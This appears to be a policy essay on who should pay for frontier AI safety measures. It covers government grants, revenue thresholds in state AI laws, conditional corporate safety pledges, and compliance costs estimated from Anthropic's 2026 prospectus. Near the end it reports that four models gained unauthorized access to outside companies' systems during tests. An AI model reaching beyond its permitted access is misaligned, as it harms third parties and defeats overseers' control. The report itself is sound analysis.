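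The UK's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems follow human intentions and stay under human control. In February 2026 it announced a total budget of £27 million and the first 60 grants, chosen from more than 800 applications. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers can also get computing power. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists recipients including LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control.

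Some of this money is private. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic funders also support the project, as do public bodies in Canada and Australia. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government promised a second round of grants for summer 2026. But the institute now writes on the project's website that it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

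The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body that funds high-risk research, has a larger £59 million program called Safeguarded AI. The program originally aimed to develop AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA funded nine teams, two of them led by Oxford researchers, to work toward such guarantees in safety-critical applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

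ARIA also planned to give £18 million to a nonprofit for machine-learning research, but canceled the award in November 2025. The program's director, David Dalrymple, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. By then ARIA had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals, so taxpayers lost that money but saved most of the £18 million. The decision fits ARIA's rule, which Ammann describes in *Safeguarded AI*, of funding only what is unlikely to happen without the agency. ARIA now offers teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build security software with machine-checked proofs, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

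These sums are small next to the industry's spending. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* puts Anthropic's operating expenses for 2025 at more than $12 billion, so the Alignment Project's £27 million would have covered about a day of the company's costs. The £27 million is also less than 2 percent of the £1.6 billion that UK Research and Innovation, the country's main research funder, has committed to AI for 2026 to 2030.

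In October 2026 the UK government announced a much larger package of about £600 million, mostly for security. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £165 million for protection against biological threats. Much of the package pays for defenses against AI-enabled attacks, such as disease surveillance and tools that find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. These defenses fit the public-good argument well because they protect the public whichever company's model an attacker uses. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the biological work with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which probably cost the companies less than their face value.

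### Should taxpayers fund rich companies?

The most obvious objection to a subsidy is that some of the money would go to the shareholders of very valuable companies. A developer that spends $400 million on qualifying research would receive $100 million under a full 25 percent credit, even if it would have spent most of the money anyway. One advantage of Sanders's stock tax, according to a defense published by the LPE Project, a network of left-leaning legal scholars, is that the bill "would not require any taxpayer funding for lucrative tech firms."

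One reply is to fund researchers outside the companies. The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000 only to universities and nonprofits, and asks them to propose research that would not happen without the money. Outside researchers can also study problems that a developer might prefer to ignore. But Haykel wants the subsidy to go to leading developers because they have the expertise and the best access to the newest models. Outsiders can get some of that access through public computing power and model credits, but when a university uses its grant to pay for a commercial model, part of the public money still goes to the developer.

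Another option is to collect the money from the industry and let a public body spend it. The public-good argument shows that someone has to organize payment on everyone's behalf, but the money doesn't have to come from general taxation. A levy of $16 million on each of the five developers would pay for the $80 million test without relying on any of them to volunteer. *Racing to Safety*, by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposes combining the two approaches by taking tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spending the money on public safety programs.

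Public funding may also weaken the pressure on companies. Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling safety a global public good could make leading developers less accountable for it. They also think the label could discourage private research if companies have to share their advances while still bearing the costs. A subsidy tied to publication would reduce the second problem by compensating companies for sharing.

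### Relabeled research

A company could also collect the subsidy by relabeling existing work. Under the Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal, research on human-AI collaboration qualifies, and much ordinary product development could fit that description. The rule on increased spending does not prevent this, because a developer that reclassifies $50 million of product research as safety research raises its reported safety spending by $50 million.

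Arbel considers this the most serious objection to research subsidies. He replies that developers already have every reason to spend on capabilities, so it would make little sense for them to risk their reputations by diverting a modest safety subsidy to that purpose. But a developer can claim the credit for research it had already planned, without diverting anything. Arbel and Eyal-Cohen also propose attestation and audits, which deal with this problem more directly.

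Requiring publication would also help, because outside researchers could judge whether the work deserved the money, and competitors could use it. But some findings would also help attackers or speed up the development of more dangerous models, so the requirement would not suit all research. ARIA, for example, expected the nonprofit chosen for its £18 million award, since canceled, to work in a secure environment and protect most of its patentable inventions as trade secrets. A government could limit credits to work that is easier to distinguish from product development, such as test methods and monitoring tools, and fund the sensitive research through grants, with inspectors allowed to see the results.

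## The case for making obligations depend on revenue or public funding

Some people would charge developers for safety measures and others would charge taxpayers, but both groups mostly agree that the measures should go ahead. A third position is that a duty should not bind a company until someone can afford to meet it. Legislators apply this idea when they exempt companies with low revenue or delay a program until public money is available, and companies apply it when they promise a safety measure only as long as competition allows.

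The basic argument is that some compliance costs do not grow with the size of the firm, so they take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Suppose an annual audit and the staff to prepare for it cost $5 million. That is 1 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but 25 percent for one that earns $20 million. If the smaller company closes or sells itself to a larger one, the public gets less competition and perhaps no extra safety. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that regulators have little time and technical expertise, and should focus on the few companies at the frontier.

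### The $500 million threshold

The California Legislature did not explain in SB 53 why it chose $500 million as the revenue threshold. It did acknowledge that smaller companies' models may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law. The state's Department of Technology must review the definition that uses this threshold every year so that it fits "well-resourced frontier developers," with the first report due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider how simple the definition is, whether companies can tell in advance if it includes them, and whether outsiders can verify that.

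Revenue does fairly well by these standards. Accountants already calculate it, and listed companies publish it. But obligations based on revenue lag when a company grows quickly. A developer that earns $3 billion in its first year of sales takes on the heavier duties only in the next year.

New York's legislature first chose a different measure, spending on computing power. According to Gluck, the bill it passed in June 2025 defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. The bill also counted some models made by distillation (training a model to imitate a more powerful one) if the computing power cost more than $5 million. It exempted universities doing academic research.

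New York later switched to California's revenue threshold, which Illinois also chose. Both states probably did this more to save developers from checking several different tests than because of their own calculations about where the threshold should be.

### Research spending as an alternative

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the threshold on a company's research budget instead. In their sample wording, the law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration and suggest that legislators could also count spending on computing power alone.

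The main objection is to using training compute to decide which models a law covers. All three states do this, since the revenue threshold only matters for a developer that has crossed 10^26 operations. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but probably took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Counting the operations is also difficult. A developer may restart a failed training run from an earlier point, or use one model to generate training data for another, and lawmakers would have to decide how much of that computing to include. States could reach different answers, and companies could arrange their training to stay just below the compute threshold.

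Research budgets change more slowly than training methods and are easier for legislators to follow. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that some dangers come from the company rather than from any one model. For example, an employee might sabotage internal safety systems, or a foreign government might steal an important algorithm.

A spending test has weaknesses too. A developer that copies published methods might build a dangerous model for much less than $1 billion. Companies also partly decide what counts as AI research, so this threshold would tempt them to classify too little of their spending that way. A tax credit for safety research has the opposite problem, because it tempts them to classify too much of their spending as safety research.

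### A laboratory with money but no sales

The most common complaint about a revenue threshold is that revenue does not measure danger. Reuters reported in September 2024 that Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded that year by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised $1 billion and planned to spend a couple of years on research before bringing a product to market. Such a company could train a model using more than 10^26 operations while earning almost no revenue.

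California's act would then require very little of the laboratory. It would not have to write a safety framework or send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It would have to publish a basic transparency report only if it made a model available to outsiders. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but if it failed to do so, the state could not impose the act's civil penalties, which apply only to large developers.

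This is a serious gap because a laboratory with no customers uses its models mainly for its own research. The summaries of internal risk are therefore the part of the act most relevant to such a laboratory, but the revenue threshold exempts it from providing them.

Whether a laboratory exceeds the revenue threshold also depends on who funds it, because only companies under common control count as affiliates. A laboratory with $3 billion from ten minority investors stays below the threshold, but the same laboratory would exceed it as a subsidiary of a large technology company.

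Revenue is a poor measure even of ability to pay. A laboratory with $1 billion in the bank can afford the $5 million audit in the earlier example, 0.5% of its money, even with no revenue. The table applies the three tests to three hypothetical developers. Only the first two developers have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

| Hypothetical developer | $500 million in revenue (state laws) | $100 million in training costs (New York's original bill) | $1 billion in yearly research spending (Ball and Ramakrishnan) |
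|---|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory with no sales, $300 million in training costs and $1.2 billion in research spending | Exempt | Included | Included |
| Retail group with $50 billion in revenue, one model trained for $60 million and $200 million in research spending | Included | Exempt | Exempt |
| Chatbot company with $2 billion in revenue and $1.5 billion in research spending | Exempt | Exempt | Included |

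A law that dropped the 10^26 requirement and applied to any developer above either the revenue threshold or the research threshold would include all three. It would then burden the retail group, whose $60 million model may be well behind the frontier. The expert group that advised California's governor in June 2025 preferred to combine several factors, including a model's benchmark performance, number of commercial users and level of risk, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. Revenue is a rough substitute for the number of users, but it gives little information about performance or risk.

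Basing obligations on research spending instead of revenue would cover a laboratory that spends heavily on research but has little or no revenue, while still exempting small firms. The change would matter most for duties that concern a company's internal use of its models. A company with no customers can reasonably wait to take on duties that protect customers, such as reporting a model's intended uses.

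### CalCompute's missing appropriation

In SB 53, only the plan for CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, depends on public funding. The state therefore doesn't have to carry out its part if the money isn't provided, but companies have no similar exemption.

The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had already made CalCompute conditional on funding in the same way.

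The state Department of Justice also said it could implement an earlier version of SB 53 only with additional funding. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of that version, reports that the department expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year, a cost it could not absorb. Legislators did not make the companies' duties conditional on this funding. They later gave the job of receiving incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services and left enforcement with the attorney general.

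The Government Operations Agency, which was to run the consortium planning CalCompute, estimated that the planning would cost only $2.5 million, though it could not provide a breakdown. But in May 2026 the state omitted CalCompute from its budget, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026).

The state was not short of money that month. The California Budget & Policy Center's *Understanding the Governor's 2026-27 May Revision* reports that the three-year revenue forecast had just risen by $16.8 billion. The California Senate Republican Caucus' *2026-27 Enacted Budget* attributes part of the improvement in the state's finances to the AI industry. The Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) puts total spending for the year at $351.7 billion. The planning money would have been about $7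 of every $1 million spent.

The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the cluster, notes on its website that the state cannot set up the consortium described in the act without an appropriation. An independent group that was already working with the agency formed a consortium anyway, with the agency's approval. Its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that the group had the connections to do it. The consortium includes researchers from seven California universities and expects to deliver its report by January 1, 2027, the date in the act. The volunteers appear to be doing the state's planning while the section that calls for it remains inactive. They cannot build the cluster this way, because it requires computer hardware and permanent staff.

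The delay affects safety because outside researchers could use the cluster to test advanced models, as a report published by the Government Operations Agency on November 16 recommends. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts behind the recommendations would fund CalCompute with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. Companies would have to pay $25 million in audit fees for a 10 percent surcharge to raise just the $2.5 million for planning. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra supported funding CalCompute during his campaign.

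### Should companies get the same condition?

Some people would go further and make private duties depend on public funding as well. American telecommunications law has a limited version of this rule. It excuses telephone companies from modifying some older equipment for wiretaps unless the government pays.

The best argument for extending the public funding condition to AI is that it makes legislators consider the cost. Suppose a security rule would cost developers $500 million and benefit the country by $300 million. Legislators who do not have to find the money may pass the rule anyway, because voters notice the benefit while the cost appears in company accounts. They would be less likely to pass it if they had to appropriate $500 million.

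The same condition could block a rule that costs $500 million and is worth $2 billion, for instance if the budget is tight or voters dislike giving money to AI companies. California's experience suggests this is a real danger. The state went without $2.5 million of planning even though revenue was rising and the money would have gone to a public project.

A funding condition is most reasonable when the measure mainly serves the state and the company would gain little from it. Extra protection against foreign intelligence services may be such a case. The condition is much harder to defend for a filter that stops a company's own chatbot from helping criminals. If the company may sell the chatbot without the filter until taxpayers pay for it, the company has less reason to pay for the filter itself.

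### Promises that depend on competitors

Companies also attach conditions to their own safety promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out how the company will manage the risks of more capable models. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

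The new policy separates what Anthropic promises to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company promises to publish roadmaps for its safety work and reports on the risks of its models. It recommends more demanding safeguards for all developers, but does not promise to adopt all of them if the others do not.

Defenders of making obligations depend on revenue or public funding argue that a careful company that stops alone loses its market to less careful ones. The effect on overall risk depends on how those rivals respond. Suppose a careful developer's next model carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe and a rival's carries a 3 percent risk. If the careful developer withholds its model and the rival doesn't change its plans, the combined risk falls from about 4 percent to 3 percent. Withholding the model increases the combined risk only if the rival's risk rises by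 more than about one percentage point, perhaps because the rival gains customers, investment and engineers and uses them to move faster.

Competition alone does not justify going ahead, because the company also has to show that its rivals would become more dangerous if it stopped. However, a developer that falls behind may also lose the ability to test safety methods on the most advanced models and some of its influence over rules and industry standards.

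Critics object that a promise which lapses under competition binds a company to very little. Only one company at a time can have a significant lead, so if every developer promised to pause only when it was significantly ahead, the promise would bind at most one of them. It would bind none in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Outsiders may also be unable to tell how large a company's lead is, and therefore whether it has broken the promise.

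Companies could avoid part of this problem with a different condition, under which each promises to slow down if all the others do. No company would lose its position by promising first, and once every company had promised, they would all be bound.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related case in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that several other industry leaders endorsed the call for a slowdown.

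The evaluators could help companies coordinate, because a company is more likely to slow down if someone it trusts can check that its rivals have done the same. So far there are only public endorsements. An agreement would need to specify what each company must stop, for how long, and what happens if one continues. The federal government could impose such terms on American companies, but President Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy", so the terms would probably have to come from the companies or the states.

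### Waiting for proof that the benefits exceed the costs

A stricter condition would bar the government from requiring a safety measure until someone has shown that its benefits exceed its costs. US federal agencies have worked under a similar rule since 1981, when President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 told them to regulate only if the potential benefits to society outweighed the potential costs. President Clinton replaced it in 1993 with an order that requires the benefits to "justify" the costs and recognizes that some of both are hard to quantify. These orders apply to federal agencies, so a state legislature can pass an AI law without such a test.

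The condition guards against waste. An audit that detects nothing costs money every year and may reassure people who ought to be worried. A delayed release can also hurt people who would have benefited from the model, such as patients waiting for a new drug.

Nobody can measure the benefit of preventing a catastrophe that has never happened. The $200 million safeguard from the earlier example, which protects against $100 billion of harm, breaks even if it lowers the probability of disaster by 0.2 percentage points. If expert estimates of the reduction range from 0.05 to 2 points, the expected benefit is between $50 million and $2 billion, and a strict reading of the condition would block the safeguard. If the true reduction is 0.9 points, as in that example, each release without the safeguard costs society a net $700 million on average.

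Developers also hold much of the evidence. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applied only to models with clearly dangerous properties, companies would have a reason not to look for those properties. Requiring proof of benefits first would create a similar problem, because a developer could postpone a costly duty by not studying the risk.

It makes sense to treat duties that produce information differently from duties that require expensive safeguards. Suppose a $5 million audit has a 1 percent chance of leading a developer to adopt a safeguard with a net value of $700 million. The audit is then worth $7 million on average, more than it costs. Ball and Ramakrishnan see reducing uncertainty as perhaps the chief task of AI regulation for now. Required reports are one of the main ways to do this, and legislators would lose them if they had to resolve the uncertainty first.

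The case for demanding proof is stronger for long pauses, or for reserving a third of research budgets for safety, because these measures could cost billions of dollars. But a government could still reasonably act on a range of estimates. Governments already insure against floods and prepare for wars without proof that the spending will pay off.

### Who gets a veto?

The main objection to all of these conditions is that whoever controls the money can block a safety measure without arguing that it is unnecessary. California's leaders could abandon CalCompute by leaving it out of a budget, without having to repeal the section on it or defend their decision.

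A duty that needs new money every year is especially likely to lapse. If a legislature has an 80 percent chance of renewing the funds each year, the duty has only about a 33 percent chance of lasting five years without a gap. Gaps are a particular problem for security, because a spy needs only one successful theft.

A revenue threshold lets a developer avoid an obligation by keeping its revenue low, but few companies would turn down $500 million in sales to avoid a $5 million audit. The exemption matters mostly for laboratories that were going to keep their models to themselves anyway. When companies' promises depend on what their competitors do, the least careful company can release the others from their promises by deciding to continue. Requiring proof of a safety measure's benefits gives whoever holds the evidence some of the same power to block it.

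Supporters of funding conditions can reply that a lack of money already limits duties that have no such condition. California's Department of Justice said it could not implement SB 53 without more staff, although the law does not make its duties depend on funding. A company may ignore a reporting duty if no official reads the reports. Public money for enforcement therefore matters even when the company pays for compliance, though employees and the public can still hold a company to an unfunded duty.

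Legislators could also keep the financial help while limiting the veto. They could set a date for a security duty to begin whether or not public money has arrived, and promise to reimburse half the cost if the money comes. Companies would then have a reason to lobby for the appropriation instead of hoping it fails. A law could require a cheaper version of the measure until the funding arrives. For a small laboratory, this might mean a short risk assessment every year and a full audit only when it could afford one.

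### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement about who should pay is moral. Showing that a subsidy is efficient will not persuade someone who believes that companies must always pay for the risks they create. But much of the disagreement depends on facts that evidence could settle.

The case depends first on how much the measures cost compared with what developers can afford. If audits and reports take a tiny share of a frontier developer's budget, the case for making its obligations depend on public funding is weak, even if there are good reasons to help smaller firms. If a long pause or protection against foreign states would threaten the company's survival, it is easier to defend both public funding and making the obligations conditional.

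If companies with low revenue can build models as dangerous as those of the market leaders, a revenue threshold exempts some of the companies that most need oversight. Defenders of the present threshold have to assume that dangerous models will remain expensive to build and that the companies that build them will soon have high revenue.

The choice between subsidies and charges depends on how developers respond to each. A subsidy achieves little if companies would have done the research anyway, and companies may comply with a mandate on paper without reducing risk. The case for letting a company's promise depend on its competitors rests mainly on whether rivals become more dangerous when that company slows down.

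Finally, how well a funding condition works depends on how reliably governments provide the money. If they usually pay on time and keep paying, the condition mostly affects who bears the cost. If they often do what California did with CalCompute, the condition determines whether the measure happens at all.

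## What safety measures cost frontier developers and what they can afford

Most published estimates of the cost of AI rules cover paperwork, which is probably the smallest of the five kinds of cost. The most expensive measures, such as protecting a model from a foreign intelligence service, appear to have no public price. The best evidence on their cost comes from developers' financial accounts. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before its initial public offering, so the most detailed figures cover only that company.

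### Reports and documentation

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) puts the cost of meeting the EU's obligations for general-purpose models at 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations. The higher share presumably applies to the smaller models, because documentation costs about the same whatever the model's size. If so, a developer that invests $1 billion in a model would spend roughly $700,000 on compliance.

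The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, used the European Parliament's draft of the act, which it considered the most demanding version, and called its own assumptions very conservative. But it also used the result to argue for stricter rules, and legislators changed the text before adopting it.

There appears to be no official estimate to compare this with. The European Commission assessed the costs of the act in 2021, before legislators added the duties on general-purpose models. Developers can now show the Commission that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the code's only mention of cost is that work on systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources." The article also cites a German government estimate of about $600,000 to get started and $100,000 a year afterwards, but that estimate is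 for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which fall under a different part of the act.

The US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made developers of advanced models report to it every quarter. According to Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, the department expected this to take 5,000 hours of work a year in total, for between zero and 15 companies. That is 333 hours each for 15 companies, or 1,000 hours each for five. Three industry groups replied that the total was far too low. An executive at a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company.

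Will Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also estimated the cost of complying with New York's RAISE Act. He used several language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need. The estimates, which he repeats in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (2025), ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $150 to $250 an hour, one model's rate for senior legal and technical staff, the first year would cost between $160,000 and $700,000. New York has since amended the act. There appear to be no comparable estimates for California's SB 53 or Illinois's SB 315.

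### How far to trust Rinehart's estimates

Rinehart's work also includes a much larger figure, California's official estimate that one set of risk assessments would cost businesses a total of $89 million to $354 million in the first year. These are privacy assessments, which ordinary companies must carry out if they sell personal information or use software to make important decisions about people. The state expected each assessment to take 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. The low figure assumes that 13,082 businesses would have to do one, and the high figure assumes 52,326. The range reflects uncertainty about the number of businesses, and it is almost no use for estimating what a frontier developer would pay.

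Rinehart thinks official estimates like this one are too low. He asked three language models to play a compliance officer at an affected business and estimate the hours needed in the first year. Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours, while ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250, a range that includes the official figure. The models had no records of how long the work took at real companies. Even agreement among all three would be weak evidence, because they were trained on much of the same text.

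He also cites a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office found that one agency had underestimated the burden of its paperwork by as much as $270 million, while another had overestimated its own by more than 12 million hours. These errors support his view that official estimates are unreliable but do not show that they are usually too low.

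A more basic problem is that Rinehart's ten-year totals are far higher than the state's figures imply. He values the official cost of the privacy assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion over ten years. But the state put the average first-year cost at $207 million and expected later years to cost $31 million to $62 million each, which adds up to less than $0.9 billion over ten years, even before discounting.

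The same problem seems to affect his estimate for AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending. He reports that most estimates fell between $2 million and $6 million per firm over ten years, with a high of $8.3 million. But the highest first-year estimate was $132,000, and even twice that amount each year would total only about $2.6 million over ten years.

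The hours for the RAISE Act still suggest, as a rough guide, that one to a few full-time employees could do the reporting, which fits the Commerce Department's figure. An estimate would have to be too low by a factor of a hundred before the cost mattered much to a company with billions in revenue.

### Tests, audits and a $10 million program

Illinois's first audits are not due until 2028, and no auditor appears to have published a price. Rinehart asked the language model Gemini about the audits in AB 1018, but its answer gave no figure and described the time required as "highly variable." The cost depends mostly on how much the auditor has to examine. Ten auditors working for three months at $400 an hour would cost about $2 million, and the developer's own staff would also have to collect records and answer questions.

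Frontier developers do not seem to publish what they spend on testing models for dangerous abilities. The cost varies a lot with the kind of test. Suppose an automated test has 1,000 tasks and the model attempts each one ten times. If each attempt uses $5 of computing power, the test would cost $50,000. To learn whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, testers have to recruit participants, supervise them and rent a laboratory. If this came to $10,000 for each of 100 participants, the test would cost $1 million. A developer may have to repeat both tests whenever it changes the model or its safeguards.

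A developer might therefore spend a total of $10 million a year on reports, tests and an audit. That is 2 percent of revenue for a developer at the state laws' $500 million threshold, and about 0.015 percent for one with a run rate of $65 billion. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, not audited annual revenue or profit. Anthropic's run rate had reached $81 billion by October 31, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). A program that cost ten times as much would take about 0.12 percent of that run rate.

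The largest developers can afford these measures under any reasonable estimate. The cost would be noticeable for a developer near the threshold, especially one with little capital.

### Security against foreign states

In 2024 the research organization RAND described five levels of security for model weights, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. No developer or government appears to have published the cost of reaching the top levels. The EU requires cybersecurity protections for models with systemic risk but does not specify how much developers should spend on them.

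A contractor could price the equipment and buildings, but the slowdown in research is harder to estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing power for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At that rate, security rules that made this work 5 percent less productive would waste almost $600 million of computing power a year, which could easily be more than the guards and locks cost.

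Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first main stage of training, for a new frontier model by more than a month while it strengthened its protections against theft of the weights. The company disclosed the delay in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports. Press accounts of the prospectus do not give the cost of the delay or specify which attackers the company had in mind.

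### Computing power for safety research

OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to a safety team but, by Arbel's account, gave it only 1 to 2 percent. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. Twenty percent of that would be roughly $1 billion, and 1 to 2 percent would be roughly $50 million to $100 million. The actual promise was smaller, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured when it made the promise. Anthropic's estimate of 6 percent for one week of July 2026 comes to about $14 million for the week, or $710 million a year, at its average spending rate for the first half of 2026.

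Bengio and colleagues call for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, which would cost much more. The table applies that share to computing power alone.

| Developer and period | Computing power for research | One third of it | One third as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | $1.7 billion | Not calculated |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $1.4 billion | 30 percent |
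| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | $2.0 billion | 12 percent |

The Anthropic figures for 2025 come from Epoch AI, which relied on press reports of the company's projections late that year. Epoch AI puts total spending at about $9.7 billion, of which $2.7 billion went to running models for customers. That leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. If all of that had been for research, a third of the whole research budget would have been $2.3 billion. The cost of the recommendation for 2025 was therefore somewhere between $1.4 billion and $2.3 billion. (CNA's figure for Anthropic's total expenses that year was higher, at more than $12 billion, probably because Epoch AI started from a projected loss that left out depreciation.)

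The 2026 figure is also less certain because it includes Anthropic's internal use of Claude, not all of which is research.

Epoch AI estimates that about $500 million of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 went to the final training runs of the models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments, basic research and generating training data. A third of that year's research computing budget would have paid for the final training runs more than three times over.

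### Pauses, delays and refused customers

The cost of a delay depends mostly on what the developer does with its chips in the meantime and whether its customers wait. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by $10 billion in October 2026. If all of this growth depended on new models, and a one-month delay pushed it back by a month, Anthropic would lose about $830 million in revenue for each month it stayed behind its original path, or $10 billion over a year. Tom's Hardware calculates that the company kept 66 cents of every dollar of revenue after payments to partners, marketing and the cost of serving customers, so the yearly loss after those expenses would be about $6.6 billion.

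The month-long delay to pre-training probably cost far less. Existing models account for some of the growth. Anthropic also told investors that customers consistently wanted more computing power than it had, which limits how much a new model could add to sales. Chips waiting for a training run can serve some of those customers. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing power, which cost it much more than its long contracts, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Any research chips it could use for customers instead would have saved some of that money.

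The delay could still cost more than $6.6 billion if customers moved to a rival and did not return. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Because its products go out of date so quickly, the company has good reason to fear even a short delay.

Anthropic also suspended certain cybersecurity tests and its riskier training exercises after accidents. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that four of its models gained unauthorized access to outside companies' systems during tests, because a contractor's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. If the suspension had left a tenth of Anthropic's research chips idle for a month, it would have wasted about $100 million. It probably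 wasted less, since researchers could use the chips for other work.

The prospectus contains a much larger figure that has received less attention as a safety cost. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. The company keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates, then restricts or blocks them.

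Blocking all of these customers at once would have cost less than the full amount, because others were waiting for the same chips. Some of the violations were probably commercial and had little to do with safety. But if even a tenth of this revenue came from dangerous uses, refusing it would cost at least $170 million, or 17 times the $10 million program of reports, tests and audits. This cost also grows with sales, unlike an audit fee.

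### Keeping retired models

Some proposed measures are meant to protect the AI models themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public for at least as long as the company exists, partly because it thinks models might have interests that matter morally. Preserving the weights would also benefit researchers who want to study old models and users who are attached to them.

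Storing a model's weights is cheap. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so at $25 per terabyte per month, one copy costs $600 a year. Ten copies in secure locations would probably cost less than one employee.

Keeping the models available to users is much more expensive. Anthropic says it retires old models because the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number. Each model needs its own chips on standby, even if few people use it. Anthropic has not published its own figures, but if a model needed at least 100 chips at $2 an hour each, it would cost at least $1.75 million a year, and 20 old models would cost at least $35 million.

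Requiring developers to preserve model weights would cost them almost nothing, but requiring them to keep every model running would cost more with each new release. Developers could reduce that cost by running old models only on certain days or only for researchers.

### Losses, cash and commitments

Revenue is a poor guide to what a developer can spend on safety, because most of it may already be going to suppliers. Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the nine months to September 30, 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Taken at face value, these figures would mean the company could not afford anything, including safety measures.

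But about $94.3 billion of the loss was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that investors can exchange for shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that the notes become more valuable when the company does, and that accounting rules require Anthropic to record the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

The operating loss, which compares revenue with the cost of running the business, is more useful here. It was $693 million in the first half of the year and $567 million in the third quarter, or about 4 percent of revenue over the nine months. The first half included Anthropic's first profitable quarter, with operating income of $974 million from April to June. A $10 million program would have made little difference to any of these results, but new spending equal to a third of the research computing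 budget would have turned the profitable quarter into a loss.

Anthropic has plenty of cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. His conclusion that the company is profitable is too generous given the operating loss, since a company can take in more cash than it spends and still make a loss if, for example, it pays its staff partly in shares.

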